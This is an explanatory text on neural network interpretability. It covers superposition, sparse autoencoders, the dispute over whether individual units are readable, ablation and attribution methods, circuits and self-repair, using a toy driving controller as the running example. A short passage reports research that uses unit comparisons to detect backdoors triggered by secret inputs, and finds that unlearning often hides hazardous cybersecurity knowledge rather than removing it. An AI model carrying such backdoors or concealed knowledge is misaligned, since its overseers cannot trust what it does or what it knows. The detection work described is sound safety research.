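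The trouble comes when hazards coincide. With a short gap and a pedestrian together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two hazards reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the activations cancel to zero and the later layer receives no sign of any hazard. If each hazard is present in 5% of states, independently of the others, then two or more coincide in only 0.7% of states, and the scheme costs little on average. If each is present half the time, they coincide in half of all states, and the scheme is useless. (A controller that failed only when hazards coincided would still be a bad controller.)

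Neither of these units has a single meaning. The second is positive for pedestrians and negative for red lights. Some researchers call a unit's positive and negative sides poles and count them separately. The second unit then has one job per pole, while the first unit's negative pole has two. Larger networks have much more room for concepts to share units. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so any two concepts need to overlap only slightly.

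Mixed units don't prove superposition. Suppose there are only two hazards, and that one sets the two units to 0.71 and 0.71 while the other sets them to 0.71 and −0.71. Each unit responds to both hazards, but the two vectors are at right angles, so a later layer can read each hazard perfectly even when both are present. The engineer only needs to look along the right directions, which are weighted sums of the units. Here they are 0.71 times the first unit plus or minus 0.71 times the second.

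### Sparse autoencoders

With true superposition, no set of two directions at right angles will separate three hazards. The usual remedy is the sparse autoencoder, the second network that rewrites activations as a few items from a long learned list. The items are called features. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a public release for one of Alibaba's language models, computes

z = ReLU(W₁ · (x − b) + c)

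x̂ = W₂ · z + b

Here x is a list of 4,096 activations from the model, and z holds the strengths of 16,384 features. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b and c are lists of biases, and x̂ is the network's attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training typically makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of features at once, and they would be no easier to interpret than the units. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

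Suppose a sparse autoencoder for the three hazards uses the three arrows as both W₁ and W₂, with zero biases. When only a pedestrian is present, only the pedestrian feature is active and the copy is exact. In the more dangerous situation where the gap is also short, both features have a strength of 0.5 and the copy is 0.25 and 0.43, half the size of the original, even though the features are named correctly.

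This method takes considerable resources. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 features, W₁ and W₂ together hold about 134 million numbers, and they cover only one place in one layer. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, a release for a smaller model in the same family, was trained on 200 million tokens of text and has 16 features for every input number. After training, someone still has to describe each feature and test the description, as with units.

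Imperfect copies also make the model's predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of using one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time to replace the activations at a single layer of a language model's residual stream. The predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolation and is two years old. But the model was using whatever the copy loses, and an inspector who reads only the features will miss it.

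Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, also report that sparse autoencoder features often do poorly in causal tests, which check whether changing a feature changes the output as its description implies. They instead build features from groups of existing units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP units are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which weakens one of the main reasons for training a second network. Researchers still train sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia lists new ones for 2026 models such as Gemma 4.

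### The cat and the car, revisited

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they misread the early evidence. The essay attracted a lot of attention because Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce that evidence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

One unit seemed to detect both cats and cars. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, Cammarata now thinks that it detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, and round things lower its activation. The older reading relied on synthesised images, which showed whiskers and fur because the training pictures included so many cats and dogs. The responses to flames and water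 are good evidence because the new description predicts them and "cats and cars" does not.

Another famous example comes from a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others. A signal for cars seemed to spread across a group of dog units, which they interpreted as the network storing the car signal for later units to read back. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the new interpretation is that the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical things facing the camera. Cammarata also reports knowing of no second published circuit of the kind the 2020 article described.

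When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the units in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% are interpretable when the network is retrained with later design improvements, at the same size and on the same training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable, but smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

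Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 units to 10 and trained the network again. If a lack of space forces unrelated things into the same unit, it should have done so here, but all ten units were readable and each covered more ground. One responded to curves and rings that ten units had previously divided by angle. This is limited evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns concepts that are rarely present, because curves appear in almost every photograph.

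Cammarata explains mixed units as the result of "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one job and picks up related ones during training. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". One worry is that a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things. Leiphone relays an example that goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Watching a unit during training, as Cammarata did, can test such an explanation, because it shows whether the steps happened in that order. It doesn't help much with repairs, because weakening the unit to change its response to broccoli will still change its response to rapeseed.

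The essay reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The 1.7% for GPT-2 came from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. Both the models and the tools changed between the two projects, so comparing the figures doesn't measure progress in either one alone.

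### Counting modes in a larger model

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, so its MLP layers contain many separate groups of units, and a small router picks a few groups for each token. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

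Units therefore seem to influence the output mostly when they fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues place most of a unit's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd. Most of h3's influence would also fall in this range, since its three firings are the top 3% of its readings in the driving log. But an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage in rare cases, as an average over the log would for h3.

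Tigges and colleagues then asked how many jobs each unit has. For each firing, they traced which earlier units drove it and which later units it affected, and they grouped firings with similar patterns into modes. Most units had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the unit's causal effect. When a unit had more than one mode, it had only a few. They accept that some units are truly polysemantic, such as a unit for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. By this method, h5 would probably have two modes, one driven by the gap and the other by the slope, even though both lead to braking.

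In a final test, a language model given a unit's written description could tell passages where the unit fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a broad description like "places in America" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text nearly as well as "Colorado" would.

In a simulation test, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the damage that ablating a unit does to the model's predictions they could undo by putting back activations predicted from the unit's description. For strong activations, they recovered 73% of what could be restored. This is better evidence than the detection score, because activations predicted from a vague description would have the wrong strengths and restore less. They also used descriptions to write passages that made units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

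### Reading a unit by what it adds

Llama's "John" unit can seem to have two jobs because it fires on both a password cracker and a Gospel, though it promotes the same word both times. Shone and Dunlap built their study around this distinction between when a unit fires and what it promotes. In a transformer, a unit adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so it can vary only the amount it adds and the sign.

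To translate that list into words, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It averages derivatives over many positions in many texts to estimate how a small change at one layer would alter the model's eventual output. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When the researchers moved units' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many units, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but most of the units involved represented something related to the fact.

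Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the lens's average, and they offer an improved lens that mostly discards them. The words "at once" are an important qualification to the 1% figure, because a unit can pass this test while firing on a dozen unrelated kinds of text, provided it adds one recognisable thing each time.

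In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that units were useful for more than detecting harmful text. Adding a unit's fixed list to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each unit in a finetuned model with the same unit in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which are responses that a secret trigger sets off. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. These uses don't require every unit to have one job, as long as an inspector can find some units whose effects are clear.

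### More units in bigger models

The 92.2% figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many units each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (ones without experts), the share of units needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more units, so the number needed went up.

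| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every unit in the largest Gemma 3 had a perfect one-line description, a full account of a single token would take 286,000 lines. An account can therefore be sparse in this sense and still be too long to read, though an engineer who wants to explain one particular choice may need far fewer lines.

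The original figure of 7.8% also omits the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a group of units that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left these units untouched. When inneratom-ai counted them, the model was keeping about 18% of its active units under the original rule. Ranking all the units together reduced the share it needed to keep to 12%.

The router may also make units look more selective than they are. It sends each expert only certain tokens, so that expert's units can look selective because of the tokens they receive, just as h5 would look like a pure gap detector in a log from a flat country. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token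 it is.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire tested. Safety work needs explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and the post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Experiments can address some of this dispute. Anyone with InceptionV1 can test how the famous unit responds to cats without V shapes and to V shapes without cats. Experiments can also test whether Goodfire's results hold under jailbreaks or with a different grouping of tokens.

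Where superposition occurs is also an open question. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP units, where the interference would cause too much noise. Among other reasons, Linsefors cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer working components than there are MLP units. If Linsefors is right, Elhage and colleagues described a real phenomenon, and Cammarata is still right that units are readable.

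The 90% is different because, as Cammarata says, it depends on what counts as one job and on the cut-off for weak activations. A unit for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one loosely defined job or as three separate ones. The audit tool had also listed "unrelated jobs" for this unit, but these often turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the units most strongly tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic. This need not contradict Cammarata, because a study that counts every range of activation will find more jobs than one that counts mainly the strongest.

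Unit 41 in the lunar lander controller raises the same problem because its formula joins several conditions with "or". Two people could agree on every activation and still disagree about whether the unit does several jobs or one job called "in the air".

Critics of the essay often disputed a different point. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that did nothing to make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Tigges and colleagues later published measurements that answer part of Potts's complaint but not Hilton's, since 90% of a network's units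 could have clear labels while the way they work together remained almost entirely mysterious. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of units matter is an open question.

### Choosing what to inspect

For a small controller, it makes sense to start with the units themselves. They require no extra work to obtain, and the network computes with them directly, so there is no copying error. If a unit has two triggers, as h5 does, the engineer can record both and check each separately before changing any weights.

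Directions are worth trying when no single unit tracks the quantity of interest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared single units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. In a controller, however, variation is a poor guide to importance. In the toy log, h3 varies less than h1, so a method that kept only the largest component would mostly describe ordinary speed control.

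A sparse autoencoder is easier to justify for the residual stream of a large model than for a layer of 64 units, particularly if Linsefors is right about where the compression happens. It also needs many examples of whatever it is supposed to find, so with three emergencies in a hundred states, it would be unlikely to learn a feature for braking.

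## Testing whether a unit affects the output

A unit can fire strongly and fit a clear description but have no effect on the output, as h4 did in the toy controller because its outgoing weight was zero. With so few units, an engineer can discover this by reading the weights. In a larger network, a unit's output passes through many later units, so the practical way to learn what the unit does is to change its activation and see what happens to the network's output.

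### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones a network depends on most. They scored each unit of several image classifiers by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class of image that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1. They then removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less, although the early layers accounted for most of this. Morcos and colleagues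 warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied a few months later that average accuracy had hidden the damage to individual classes. They used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. More than half of the units in the same layer each lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class when removed. A unit's selectivity predicted this damage to single classes well, but still predicted overall damage poorly. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none.

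Both results appear in the driving log. Removing h3, which is perfectly selective, changes the command by an average of 0.06. Removing h1 changes it by 0.8 in 63 states, an average of 0.50 over all states, so by this measure h1 matters eight times as much as h3. Damage, like sensitivity, is therefore worth reporting separately for each kind of situation.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead penalised selectivity during training. In one image classifier, they could cut it by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Rewarding selectivity made networks worse. So networks can do without selective units, but an engineer with a finished controller still has to find out which units it uses.

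How strongly a unit fires is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranked the units of five language models in several ways and removed the lowest-ranked units in each ranking. The ranking by mean activation was almost the same across text samples, but removing its lowest-ranked units ruined the models' predictions. Rankings based on gradients did much better. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the most active features in the late layers of an image model worked against the classification they seemed to represent.

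### Four ways to change a unit

The table shows what happens to the command when an engineer replaces h3's activation and leaves everything else alone.

| Intervention | Value given to h3 | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 in A, 2 in B | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean ablation | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching | its value in the other state | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Forced activation | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

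Zero ablation answers the question of what the command would be if the unit sent nothing. In state B the car would accelerate towards the vehicle in front, and in state A nothing would change. (Engineers can also zero weights, which removes connections instead of whole units.)

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a collection of inputs. It tests whether the output depends on the unit's response to this particular input, while keeping the unit at a typical level. This is useful for a unit whose activation is always around 10, because later units have adapted to that level and a zero would disrupt them. The average depends on the collection, though. In a log from heavy traffic with 30 records of state B instead of three, h3's mean would be 0.6, and replacing h3 with that mean would give a command of 0.2 in both states. Mean ablation can also do more damage than setting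 activations to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in a convolutional image network.

Patching replaces a unit's value with the value it took on another input. States A and B differ only in the gap, so exchanging h3's values tests whether the gap affects the command through h3. Here the gap's entire effect on the command passes through h3, because the patch makes the car brake in state A and accelerate in state B. The inputs stay the same throughout, whereas Jiang and colleagues changed them when they moved the lunar lander to the other side of its pad. When the other input is an arbitrary one, researchers call the procedure resample ablation.

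Forced activation, often called steering, sets the unit to a value the engineer chooses. It shows what the unit can do, which may differ from what it normally does. In state A, for example, setting h3 to any value above 0.8 makes the car brake, but h3 never fires in that state unless forced.

In a closed loop, the engineer must also decide how long to hold the change. Zeroing h3 for one step isolates its effect on one command, while zeroing it for a whole rollout lets the gap shrink further, so later commands differ partly because the car has reached different states. The same choice arises when researchers silence units in game-playing agents or steer robots.

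### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablating each of GPT-2's 307,200 units separately would take 307,200 runs for every input. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once from one or a few gradient computations.

The simplest score is activation times gradient. In state B, h3 is 2 and the command falls by 1 for every unit of h3, so the score is 2 × −1 = −2. This is exactly the difference between the command with h3 (−1.2) and the command without it (0.8), because the command is linear in h3. To estimate the effect of a patch instead, one multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation:

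estimated change = (value on the other input − value on this input) × gradient

For h3 in state B, using the value from state A, this gives (0 − 2) × −1 = 2, which is again the true answer. This method is called attribution patching.

The estimate fails when the output isn't linear. Suppose the brakes reach their limit at −1, so the car treats any command below −1 as −1. In state B, the total of −1.2 becomes −1, and a small change in h3 has no effect. The gradient is zero and so is the score, although zeroing h3 would still move the command from −1 to 0.8.

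Integrated gradients deal with this by moving the unit gradually from a baseline value v′ to its actual value v and averaging the gradient along the way:

score = (v − v′) × ∫₀¹ g(v′ + α(v − v′)) dα

Here g is the gradient of the output when the engineer holds the unit at the value in brackets, and α runs from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero, h3's gradient is −1 until h3 reaches 1.8 and zero from there to 2. The average is −0.9 and the score is 2 × −0.9 = −1.8, which matches the ablation. Software averages over a limited number of points. Four evenly spaced points would give a score of −1.5, and each extra point requires another gradient computation.

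*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one gradient computation. It writes each nonlinear step as multiplication by a factor, then freezes that factor at its value for the current input. For the brake limit, the factor is −1 ÷ −1.2, or 0.83. h3's score is then 2 × −1 × 0.83 = −1.67, and h1's is 2 × 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.67. The scores add up exactly to the command of −1, but h3's score differs slightly from its true ablation effect of −1.8.

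In a transformer, RelP freezes the weights that attention layers give to earlier tokens, the number by which a normalisation step divides the residual stream to keep its size steady, and the multiplier inside each unit's nonlinear function. Gated units need one more rule because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the gradient for each is the other number, so multiplying each by its gradient gives two scores of 12, which add up to 24 although the product is only 12. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to 12.

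Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, scores from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patching, while scores from RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The researchers added up the scores within each output, so these correlations may not hold for single units.

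Any of these methods can also fail if the analyst scores the wrong output. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in four small models that solve maths problems step by step. Scoring the final answer gave a nearly useless ranking, because a model that has already worked out the answer in its text only needs to copy it. When Mishra removed the 40 lowest-ranked heads from one model and the 44 lowest-ranked from another, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower, respectively, with this ranking than with one based on the reasoning text.

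### Faithfulness and completeness

An explanation usually names several units, which researchers call a circuit, and claims that together they produce some behaviour. Testing that claim requires a number m that summarises the behaviour, such as the command or the difference between two words' scores. Write m(all) for the value in the intact network, m(none) for the value with every unit ablated, m(circuit) for the value with only the circuit's units intact, and m(rest) for the value with only the other units intact. Then

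faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) ÷ (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) ÷ (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour by itself. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed.

In state B with zero ablation, m(all) is −1.2 and m(none) is 0. The circuit {h1, h3} gives −1.2 alone, and the remaining units give 0 without it, so it is perfect. The circuit {h3} gives −2, a faithfulness of 1.67. A score above 1 is also an error, because the circuit alone makes the car brake harder than the full network does. Researchers normally average m over many inputs before dividing, so braking too hard in some states can cancel out braking too softly in others. Adding the useless h4 to the circuit would change neither score, so the number of units matters too.

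### Subject-verb agreement with two hundred units

Arora and colleagues used these two scores to compare units with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each test item was a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Harder items put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure m was the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verb forms.

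For each of four sentence patterns, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs and put the highest-scoring units into the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, setting every unit outside it to that unit's mean activation.

Earlier studies used the MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the layer's final weight matrix mixes them, and found circuits of the same quality that were about 100 times smaller. Their likely explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favors individually meaningful units during training. No such function acts on the separate entries of the output.

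With integrated gradients, circuits of units were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The difference disappeared with RelP, which brought both scores close to perfect with about 200 units and used one gradient computation per input instead of ten. The results were similar in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and when attribution used single sentences instead of matched pairs. So part of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders came from reading units in the wrong place and scoring them with a weaker method.

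RelP has less of an advantage for larger components. On a public benchmark of circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP layers, Arora and colleagues measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. The average gap was 0.74 for random circuits and 0.08 for both RelP and a form of ordinary attribution patching.

### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and Arora and colleagues also tested a task that takes two steps of reasoning. They gave a chat version of the same model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Earlier work at Anthropic had traced those steps in another model by training a replacement for its MLP layers.

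On the Dallas question, 257 units passed the attribution threshold. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

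One unit from the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value across the 50 questions, and in most cases this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Changing the "Texas" units changes the answer in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the model represents and uses the intermediate step. The result is weaker evidence that the six groups are the whole mechanism. The researchers chose the 23 units partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 also passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

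### Activations the network never produces

An ablation can put a network in a condition that never occurs in use, and the damage then comes from both that condition and the loss of the unit. h3 is always either 0 or 2 in the driving log, so even setting it to its mean, 0.06, gives it a value it never takes. Forcing a unit to a value can also create an unnatural combination. h1 and h2 can't normally both fire, because the car can't be too slow and too fast at once, but forcing h2 to 1 in state A makes both fire. The toy controller adds up the two effects. A deeper network might respond unpredictably, because its later layers weren't trained on such combinations.

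Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far an ablation goes by comparing two matched inputs, such as a true statement and a false one. If the unit's activation is a on the current input and a′ on its partner, then replacing a with the value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) ÷ 2

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For h3 in state B with state A as the partner, zero ablation is a dose of −1, so it sets h3 to a value it takes in state A. But if a unit has an activation of 12 on the original input and 10 on the partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −11, far outside the range of −1 to 1. Mean ablation can also overshoot when the two activations are close together. Checking the replacement value against the unit's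 recorded range, and trying several values within that range, helps avoid this problem.

### Backup units and counterweights

An ablation may also show no effect because another unit makes up for the loss. Suppose the car controller has a sixth unit, also with an outgoing weight of −1.0:

h6 = ReLU(0.5·x2 − 1 − h3)

In state B, h6 is zero because h3 cancels it. If an engineer zeroes h3, h6 rises to 2 and the command stays at −1.2. The direct effect of h3 through its outgoing weight is still −2, but its total effect is zero because h6 compensates. Measuring completeness can detect this compensation. The circuit {h1, h3} has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves a braking contribution of −2 from h6, so its completeness is 1.67 instead of 0.

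McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later attention layer compensated by contributing more to the answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this self-repair also happens when single attention heads are ablated, in several families of models. They measured it as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next.

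Perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed head came from normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. With zero ablation, this could raise the score of the correct word even when the removed head had supported that word.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler account of the rest. A unit might add 0.5 to the car's command for every 1 of h3's activation. In state B, it would add 1 while h3 subtracts 2. Zeroing h3 would remove both effects, so the command would change by 1 instead of 2, even though no backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later units and directions they tested responded almost in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. They chose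 the candidates for their links to words about truth and tested only one task, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

An engineer can tell whether the other unit is a backup or a counterweight by checking its activation before ablating anything. The backup h6 is inactive in the intact controller, whereas a counterweight is already active.

### Effects that appear only in groups

When several units carry the same signal, removing any one of them may have almost no effect. In a small language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating an interpretable unit that separated function words from content words barely changed the predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, which removed the signal from every unit that carried it, harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Removing a group can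 also have little effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed 15 sparse autoencoder features that each responded to a particular name, and GPT-2 still chose the right name in 98% of prompts.

Mishra measured how large a group of units has to be before the effect of ablating it is reliable. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median effect of ablating one unit was about a quarter of the disturbance that rounding errors alone could cause. The correlation between rankings from two halves of the data was 0.06 for single units and 0.78 for groups of 100. Adding up the effects of single units did not predict the effect of ablating them together, and in 90% of the groups the sum had the opposite sign.

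This result is compatible with the single unit that switches Llama's answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Mishra measured the average loss over long passages of reasoning, to which any one unit contributes little. Arora and colleagues measured one answer, after selecting the units most likely to affect it. A single unit is much more likely to show an effect when the output is that narrow.

Removing two units together can also have less effect than removing either one alone. If one unit adds 5 to the command and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one makes the command wrong by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a network's weights into parts, therefore requires that the output stay about the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is removed. In a controller with a few dozen units, an engineer can at least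 test every pair.

### Comparing with random units

Removing any units from a network may do some harm, so the damage from removing chosen units should be compared with the damage from removing random ones. Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most for a class and lost over 40% of the accuracy on that class, while removing random units made a negligible difference. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced 26 units that responded to classical music and jazz, which did more harm than silencing random units. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) drew five random sets of units, a sensible precaution because removing the targeted units lowered accuracy by only about 3%.

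The random units should also fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. In state B, a random choice might be h2, which is inactive there. Removing h2 changes nothing, so any active unit would look important next to it. h1 is a fairer comparison because its activation is 2, the same as h3's. Zeroing h1 changes the command from −1.2 to −2.0, so the car brakes harder, whereas zeroing h3 makes it accelerate.

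## Computing how sensitive an output is to each weight

An engineer who knows that h3 makes the car brake in state B may next want to soften that braking by changing weights or biases. The command's sensitivity to h3's outgoing weight in state B was 2, which equals h3's activation there because of a general rule.

### Activation times backward signal

Take a weight w that carries the activation a of a sending unit to a receiving unit. The receiving unit adds w·a to its other inputs, so raising w by a small amount ε raises its total by a·ε. Let δ stand for the rate at which the network's output changes with that total. The output then changes by δ·a·ε, and dividing by ε gives the sensitivity:

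∂u/∂w = a · δ

The usual name for δ is the backward signal, because software works it out from the output towards the input. At the output it is 1. For a hidden unit,

δ = σ′(total) × (w₁·δ₁ + w₂·δ₂ + …)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the unit's outgoing weights, δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the backward signals at the units they lead to, and σ′ is the slope of the unit's fixed function. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't. A bias acts like a weight from a unit that always outputs 1, so the output's sensitivity to the bias is δ.

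In state B, h3 fires and its only outgoing weight is −1.0, so its backward signal is −1. The weight from x2 to h3 carries 6, so the output's sensitivity to it is 6 × −1 = −6. The weight from x1 to h1 carries 2 to a unit with a backward signal of 0.4, so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In state A, the sensitivity to the weight from x1 to h1 is still 0.8, but the sensitivity to the weight from x2 to h3 is 0.

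The formula gives zero in two situations. A weight out of a silent unit has a = 0, as h3's outgoing weight does in state A. A weight into a switched-off unit has δ = 0, however large its input. In state C, for example, x1 is −1, but h1 is off, so small changes to the weight between them don't affect the command. Units with smooth functions that level off at both ends also have a slope close to zero when they are fully on, so the output can be almost insensitive to a weight into a very active unit.

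Training adjusts each weight using the same product, except that the backward signal starts from the training error. The online textbook chapter *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, points out that weights out of barely active units therefore learn slowly. In a training set like the driving log, at most three examples in a hundred would correct h3's weights.

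### Computing time and a way to check the result

One forward run gives all the activations, and one backward run gives all the backward signals. Together they give the sensitivity of one output to every weight, on one input. A controller with separate outputs for steering and braking needs a backward run for each output. A language model has a score for every word in its vocabulary, so it is more practical to pick one number to analyze, such as the difference between two words' scores.

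Training software normally adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch, which hides how the gradients differ between states. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people therefore run the examples one at a time. Specialised software is faster, but it doesn't support every kind of layer.

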